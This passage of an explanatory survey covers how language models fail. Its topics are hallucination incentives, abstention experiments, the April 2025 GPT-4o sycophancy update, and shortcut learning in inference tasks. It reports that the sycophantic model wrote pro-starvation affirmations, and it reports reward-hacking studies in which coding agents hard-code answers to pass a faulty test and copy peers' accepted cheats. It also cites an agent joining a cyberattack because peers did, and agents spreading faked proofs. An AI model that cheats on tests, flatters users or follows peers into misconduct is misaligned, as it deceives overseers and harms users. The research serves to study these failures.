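A model isn't rewarded for its score on a public test, so the incentive to guess has to work through its developers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) accepts that tests don't cause hallucinations directly, but argues that scoreboards based on accuracy encourage developers to build models that guess.

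Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. They asked the questions without further instructions and then told the models always to make their best guess. These are the percentages of each kind of response:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
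|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without instructions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. With an instruction to guess, o4-mini loses its lead, so GPT-5-mini scored lower because it declined to answer, not because it knew less.

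GPT-5-mini also seems to have declined mostly questions it would have gotten wrong. When it could decline, 43 percent of its answers were right. When it had to guess, it answered about another 62 percent of the test, but its accuracy rose only 5.8 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

The team then tried a simple remedy on four stronger models. Each model answered twice and compared its answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the scores in the paper:

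| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The remedy lowered GPT-5's error rate by 30 points and its accuracy by 7 points. Most users would probably welcome this change, but it would lower the model's rank on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty the team tried.

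The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates for newer models on another factual test, AA-Omniscience. They are 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates are probably shares of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5, which answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, would then have been wrong on about 37 percent of all questions, or 0.65 times for every right answer. The site instead treats the rates as shares of all questions and calculates 1.51 wrong answers for every right one, which is impossible because GPT-5.5's right and wrong answers would add up to more than 100 percent.

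### Does declining depend on the score or the wording?

The best evidence for a learned incentive comes from changing the reward during training. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Every copy got 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", but the penalty for a wrong answer differed between copies. The training was otherwise almost identical.

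With no penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2 percent wrong and declined about 60 percent of the hard puzzles but only 10 percent of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything. The puzzles were the same in each case, so a misleading cue in them can't explain the differences.

Stating a penalty in the prompt had much less effect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for an error, and the models still typically declined to answer fewer than 1 percent of questions. The four models in Kalai's 2026 study declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored better by declining every question.

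Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, varying the prompt's wording and the stated threshold separately. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

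These small models seem to have treated the phrase "I abstain" as a cue. Even when Moon told them how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, they still barely responded to the threshold. A reader who saw only how often they declined could have mistaken this for caution.

Larger models seem to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. The models' confidence predicted whether they declined far better than the topic or type of question did. Raising the internal signal for confidence in Gemma 3 27B made the model decline less often, and lowering it made the model decline more often.

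A model that has a confidence signal may still apply the wrong threshold to it. Moon notes that GPT-4o declined 47 percent of Kumaran's questions when told to answer if it was at least 10 percent confident. Each question had four options, so even a random guess had a 25 percent chance of being right.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to please users rather than give accurate answers or serve their interests. Developers can encourage it by accident when they train models on people's ratings, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

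Suppose training scores each answer for accuracy and for user approval. A correct answer that contradicts the user gets 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a wrong answer that agrees gets 0 and 0.9. If both scores count equally, the correct answer has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.45. If accuracy counts for only 20 percent of the total, the wrong answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.60. The model would then learn to agree even if it could tell that the user was wrong.

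Something like this may have happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an update completed on 25 April made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. In one case, reported by Bloomberg according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

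The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on the company's usual tests, and the users who tried it before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

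This account supports the view that an incentive caused the sycophancy, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update, so the size of the change is unclear.

Researchers could test this better by training two copies of a model that differ only in how much their training rewards user approval. They could also check for simpler causes by attributing the same false claim to the user in one prompt and to a stranger in another. A model that just repeats words from its prompt should accept both about equally often, while one that has learned to please should accept the user's claim more often. A model that treats a phrase such as "I think" as a cue to agree might agree even with a user who has asked it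 to find mistakes.

### Passing a test that is wrong

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026) studied it in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. If a correct program returns 7 for some input but the test expects 8, an agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 8 for that input alone. The instructions prohibited this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

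Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six commercial models, and fixed the predictions and analysis in advance. Most agents used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, and an automatic checker marked each program as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

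That comparison may exaggerate the effect. It appears to come from teams that produced their own records, so the agents that saw cheats may also have had problems on which cheating was easier. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by putting the same cheat into the record and changing what agents read about it. These are some results for gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
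|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised its author | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

The set-ups differed in other ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The results also varied greatly between models. An accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17 to 58 percent, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

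### Are the agents copying?

Imitation can't explain the increase from 6 to 44 percent. An agent that sees a cheat in the record may imitate it, but these agents had no cheat to imitate and had only learned what would count as success. Agents that had read about the audit also cheated less, although the program was the same.

But examples clearly had their own effect. Most agents copied a cheat even when its automatic label was "rejected". An example shows how to pass the faulty test, which no correct program can pass. Agents also copied cheats written by another agent much more often (48 of 84) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84), which suggests that the example's style or method matters.

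In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the tendency to repeat words from the prompt doesn't fully explain the imitation. The agents seem to have picked up an approach from the record, and the label made them more willing to use it. If this is pattern matching, the pattern came from the prompt and not from training, as with the outdated blood pressure readings.

The habit carried over mostly when the earlier conversation was still in the prompt. When an agent went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, it cheated 70 percent of the time if it had seen a cheat accepted and 32 percent if it hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

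Training may have made the models prone to imitation. Redwood Research suggests that training models to assist other agents could teach them to copy their peers by default. It quotes an agent involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as noting that the attack was outside its intended task but that its peers were doing it. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the message board that spread the idea may have had less influence than it seems, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

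Agents that share a record don't all respond to it the same way. tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which a method for faking proofs spread through a group of agents, who used it to clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected, for example by warning others or filing complaints.

Vaid's experiments didn't change the models' training, so they can't show that past rewards made the models willing to cheat. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model with faulty tests that reward cheating and another with hidden tests that catch it, then show both the same record. If only the first copy cheated, the reward would be the likely cause, but if both did, imitation would be a better explanation.

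Rewards and associations learned from text can also jointly cause failures. mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes researchers who found that a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in other ways. Adding a line to the training prompt that said cheating was acceptable stopped this wider misbehaviour. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its pretraining text that cheating goes with other misconduct, and that the added line broke this association. If so, the reward taught the model to cheat, and the association led it to misbehave more widely.

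## Where does the syntax finding belong among known failures?

A model can learn the link between grammar and topic from its training examples, even if nobody rewards it for bad answers. Shaib and colleagues identify the study most similar to their own as a 2019 test of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the early evidence on shortcuts in language comes from this task.

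### Clues in the sentences people wrote

To build training data for the task, researchers gave crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. The instructions for a dataset called SNLI used "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example. The three answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

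In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone, although the task should be impossible without the first. The classifier was right on 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset. Always choosing the most common answer would score about 35 percent on either.

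They called the clues annotation artefacts. Workers often contradicted a sentence by negating it, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. "Cat" did too, probably because many of the original sentences described pictures of dogs.

Models given both sentences also seemed to use the clues. The best of three scored 93.4 percent on the SNLI items that the simple classifier got right and 72.7 percent on the rest. The gap may overstate their reliance on clues, since the remaining items could be harder for other reasons.

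Deleting the easy items can create new clues. If developers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear only in the other two kinds of pair and become a sign that there is no contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across the answers instead. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in sentences written by language models instead of crowd workers.

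These clues also complicate the 2025 syntax study, because one of its datasets, E-SNLI, consists of SNLI pairs with explanations added. A model could answer some items from the second sentence alone, which may partly explain why GPT-4o did so well when the instruction was nonsense.

### Ignoring grammar and relying on it too much

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for shortcuts that compare the two sentences. The simplest is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear there. A model using this rule would conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. There are also two narrower rules. One requires the words to form an unbroken stretch of the first sentence, and the other requires them to form a complete grammatical unit within it.

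The word-overlap rule gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs in the MultiNLI training data and the wrong answer for 261, so it is right 89 percent of the time. In about half of the exceptions, only the first sentence contains a negation, and a model could learn a second shortcut to handle those.

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 test pairs, half of which the rules get wrong, and tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. The models were nearly always right when the rules were right, but mostly scored below 10 percent when the rules were wrong, although guessing would give 50 percent. BERT scored 0 percent when the subject and object were swapped, though another study had found that it could handle grammar that depends on telling them apart. BERT probably had the knowledge it needed, but its training data rarely required it to use that knowledge. Adding examples like those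 in the test to the training data reduced the problem.

This study and the 2025 study are both about syntax, but they describe nearly opposite errors. BERT failed to use the grammar that showed who had paid whom, while the models in the later study relied too much on sentence form. Training a model to rely more on sentence structure could therefore fix the first error and make the second worse.

Some later models made fewer of the 2019 errors. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 got every misleading word-overlap pair right. It scored 73.5 percent on misleading pairs that shared an unbroken stretch of words and 80 percent on those that shared a complete grammatical unit. Llama 2 13B scored 42.2, 6.0 and 0.8 percent on the same three types. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its score for complete units to 94 percent but lowered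 it for unbroken stretches to 61.3 percent.

Yuan and colleagues also added true but irrelevant phrases such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 54.3 percent. They attribute the drop to reliance on negation. However, the first sentence doesn't mention green, so a careful reader might also hesitate to say the longer sentence follows from it. Adding "and green is green" instead would show how much of the drop came from the negation.

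### Which feature wins

When two features fit the training data equally well, a model may rely on one more than the other. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small language model to distinguish Spanish code from English prose. They then gave it Spanish prose and English code, and it classified them by language instead of by whether they were code.

The researchers ran 1,326 such contests between 37 features and gave each feature a strength. As with chess ratings, the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the model will learn. The predictions were right for 92.4 percent of the pairs not used to calculate the strengths. Language was one of the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it.

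These results are tentative. AI systems ran most of the experiments, and the researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, though they were about 80 percent confident in the overall picture.

If this picture is right, words such as "country" or "capital" might be stronger signs of the topic than grammar in ordinary questions. Shaib and colleagues used neutral wording, which left few signs of the topic other than grammar.

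### Accidental cues in instruction data

To turn a language model into an assistant, developers usually train it on many collections of data, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models can learn to associate a behaviour with incidental features of a collection. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

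They traced some of these errors to the public training data of the model Tülu 3. About 250 of its training examples reject false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" When asked a question in the same form, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

The researchers then trained versions of the model with fewer of these examples or with added examples about real inventions. Both changes reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims. This is better evidence of a cause than Shaib and colleagues had for GPT-4o, because Murray and colleagues knew what was in the training data and changed it. It is also the best evidence so far that balancing the data can remove this kind of shortcut. But these versions didn't go through the full reinforcement learning that normally follows,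 so the effect on a finished model is less certain.

An accidental cue can also make a model reason less. Some of Tülu 3's training tasks had labels such as "Context:" and asked for a one-word answer. When the researchers wrote logic questions in that format, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3 wrote 70 percent fewer tokens on average and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed.

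Murray and colleagues found misplaced behaviour in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models too. For example, 52 percent of the outputs from Haiku 4.5 contradicted the user without good reason, compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.5. An automated search had selected prompts likely to cause the error, so these figures don't show how often it happens in everyday use.

The early studies found shortcuts that link a word, or an overlap between sentences, to one of a few fixed labels. The 2025 syntax study found one that links a sentence's grammar to a subject area, so it can change the kind of answer the model gives. Shaib and colleagues also report it in instruction-tuned models, which were trained on far more varied text than the models of 2019. The Tülu 3 results suggest that grammar is only one of several cues to a type of request, alongside vocabulary and formatting.

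Developers can also try to weaken a shortcut without changing the examples. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a set of reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. Telling the model during training to rely on this link prevented most of the accuracy loss that the link would otherwise have caused. Naming the wrong concept worked much less well, so developers have to know what the shortcut is.

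*UNMASK* (2026) instead searches for shortcuts automatically. It raised BERT's accuracy on misleading word-overlap pairs from about 10 to 54 percent, but results varied widely between runs, and 54 percent is close to chance.

### When is a correlation spurious?

Anyone balancing data also has to decide which correlations to remove. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examines a proposal that every correlation between a single word and an answer is spurious. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" are more common in positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does, so only the correlation with "pizza" seems spurious.

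In his simplified example, half of the reviews are about pizza and half are about sushi. The chance that a pizza review is positive is:

P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α)/2

α measures the link between food and sentiment. If α is 0.6, 80 percent of pizza reviews are positive. Developers could reduce α to zero by adding positive sushi reviews and negative pizza reviews, but "delicious" would still be more common in positive reviews.

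Only a very strange dataset would have no correlation between sentiment and either "delicious" or "not". Half of the positive reviews would have to use phrases such as "was not disappointing", and half of the negative ones phrases such as "was not delicious". Neither "not" nor "delicious" would then predict the sentiment on its own, even though changing either word would reverse it.

Nearly every feature of ordinary text is therefore correlated with some answer. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowing the task, and in particular whether changing a feature should change the answer.

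The same difficulty applies to grammar. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive when it is much more common in one domain than in the data as a whole. A template that made up 20 percent of geography questions and 2 percent of all questions might qualify. But those figures don't show whether relying on it would be a mistake, because grammar sometimes affects the answer. Putting a question into the passive usually doesn't change its answer, but "Who taught Plato?" and "Who did Plato teach?" have different answers.

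### Attempts to classify failures

Song and colleagues classify failures by the type of reasoning involved and by the type of failure. The reasoning can be informal (everyday and social judgement), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (dealing with the physical world). Fundamental failures come from a model's design or training and affect many tasks, application-specific failures affect a particular area, and robustness failures appear when small changes to a question alter the model's performance.

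The syntax finding fits best under robustness, but it is less clear which type of reasoning it involves. The survey discusses sensitivity to phrasing under informal reasoning, changes to test questions that preserve their logic under formal reasoning, and irrelevant text under both. The types of failure also overlap. The survey describes cognitive biases as both fundamental and a matter of robustness, because "fundamental" refers to where a failure comes from and "robustness" to how it shows up.

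The definition of robustness also leaves out part of the syntax finding. It covers answers that change when the question barely changes. In the Paris example, the question becomes nonsense but the answer stays the same, so a test for inconsistent answers alone would miss the error.

Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, groups 15 failures by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, its input or the surrounding software, which can help an engineer decide where to look. The syntax finding resembles Vinay's "domain mismatch", in which a coherent answer belongs to the wrong subject. But Vinay attributes that failure to unfamiliar input, whereas the grammatical shortcut depends on a familiar sentence form. When the same shortcut weakens a refusal, the failure would belong under adversarial inputs, so one cause would appear in two categories.

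Vinay also describes input failures as independent of model quality. This is hard to reconcile with the logic puzzles, in which extra rules hurt some models far more than others.

Classifying individual mistakes is difficult even with fixed categories. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) sorted 30,000 chains of thought into six categories. Two people agreed on 93 percent of a sample of 300, but two AI judges agreed on only 71 percent of a separate sample of 600. The judges never agreed on "Confidence Snowballing", in which one early error spreads through otherwise correct steps. The paper reports that this type of error almost disappeared when a small model stored its numbers less precisely, though Oladri and colleagues say they have less confidence in this category.

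### Comparing failures by cause

Classifying failures by cause is more useful for choosing a remedy. The last column below rates how well a shortcut explains each failure.

| Failure | Trigger | Likely cause | Test that identifies it | Remedy with the best evidence | Explained by a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing grammar with topic | A sentence form typical of another topic | Form and topic go together in the training data | Change grammar and meaning separately | Balance the training data (tested on a similar fault) | Well |
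| Old answer to an altered puzzle | A small change to a famous puzzle | A remembered solution | Move the altered puzzle to a new setting | Reasoning models, though some still fail | Partly |
| Using irrelevant numbers or rules | Extra details that look useful | A habit of using everything in the question | Compare with neutral filler of the same length | Reasoning before answering | Partly |
| Less checking after long text | Thousands of irrelevant tokens | Shorter reasoning | Measure reasoning with and without the text | Training on such prompts, with a small gain | Not at all |
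| Missing an unstated requirement | An obvious cue, such as a short distance | The cue outweighs the requirement | Pair the question with one that lacks the requirement | State the requirement | Partly |
| Cipher errors | An unlikely message or a rare shift | A preference for likely text | Use the same cipher on likely and unlikely messages | Reasoning training | Partly |
| Miscounting letters | A question about spelling | Tokens hide letters | Compare words with random strings | Spell the word out first | Not at all |
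| Reversal curse | A fact asked in the opposite order | Left-to-right training | Teach invented facts in one order and ask in both | Train on reversed text too | Not at all |
| Failing to combine known facts | An immediate answer to a two-step question | Too little computation before the answer | Compare answers with and without written steps | Write out the first step | Not at all |
| Invented facts | A question about a rare fact | Nothing to infer it from, and rewards for guessing | Change the penalty for errors in training | Answer twice and decline if the answers differ | Not at all |
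| Sycophancy | A user's stated opinion | Rewards for approval | Attribute the same claim to the user and to a stranger | No controlled evidence; OpenAI withdrew its faulty update | Partly |

"Partly" covers several situations. When a model gives the old answer to an altered puzzle, it may be relying on memory more than on a cue. In the car-wash error, the model gives too much weight to a relevant cue. The GPT-4o sycophancy incident doesn't show whether cues in the wording played any part.

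A fix for one failure can also cause another. The examples that led Tülu 3 to deny true inventions came from a collection of about 11,000 prompts meant to make the model less sycophantic.
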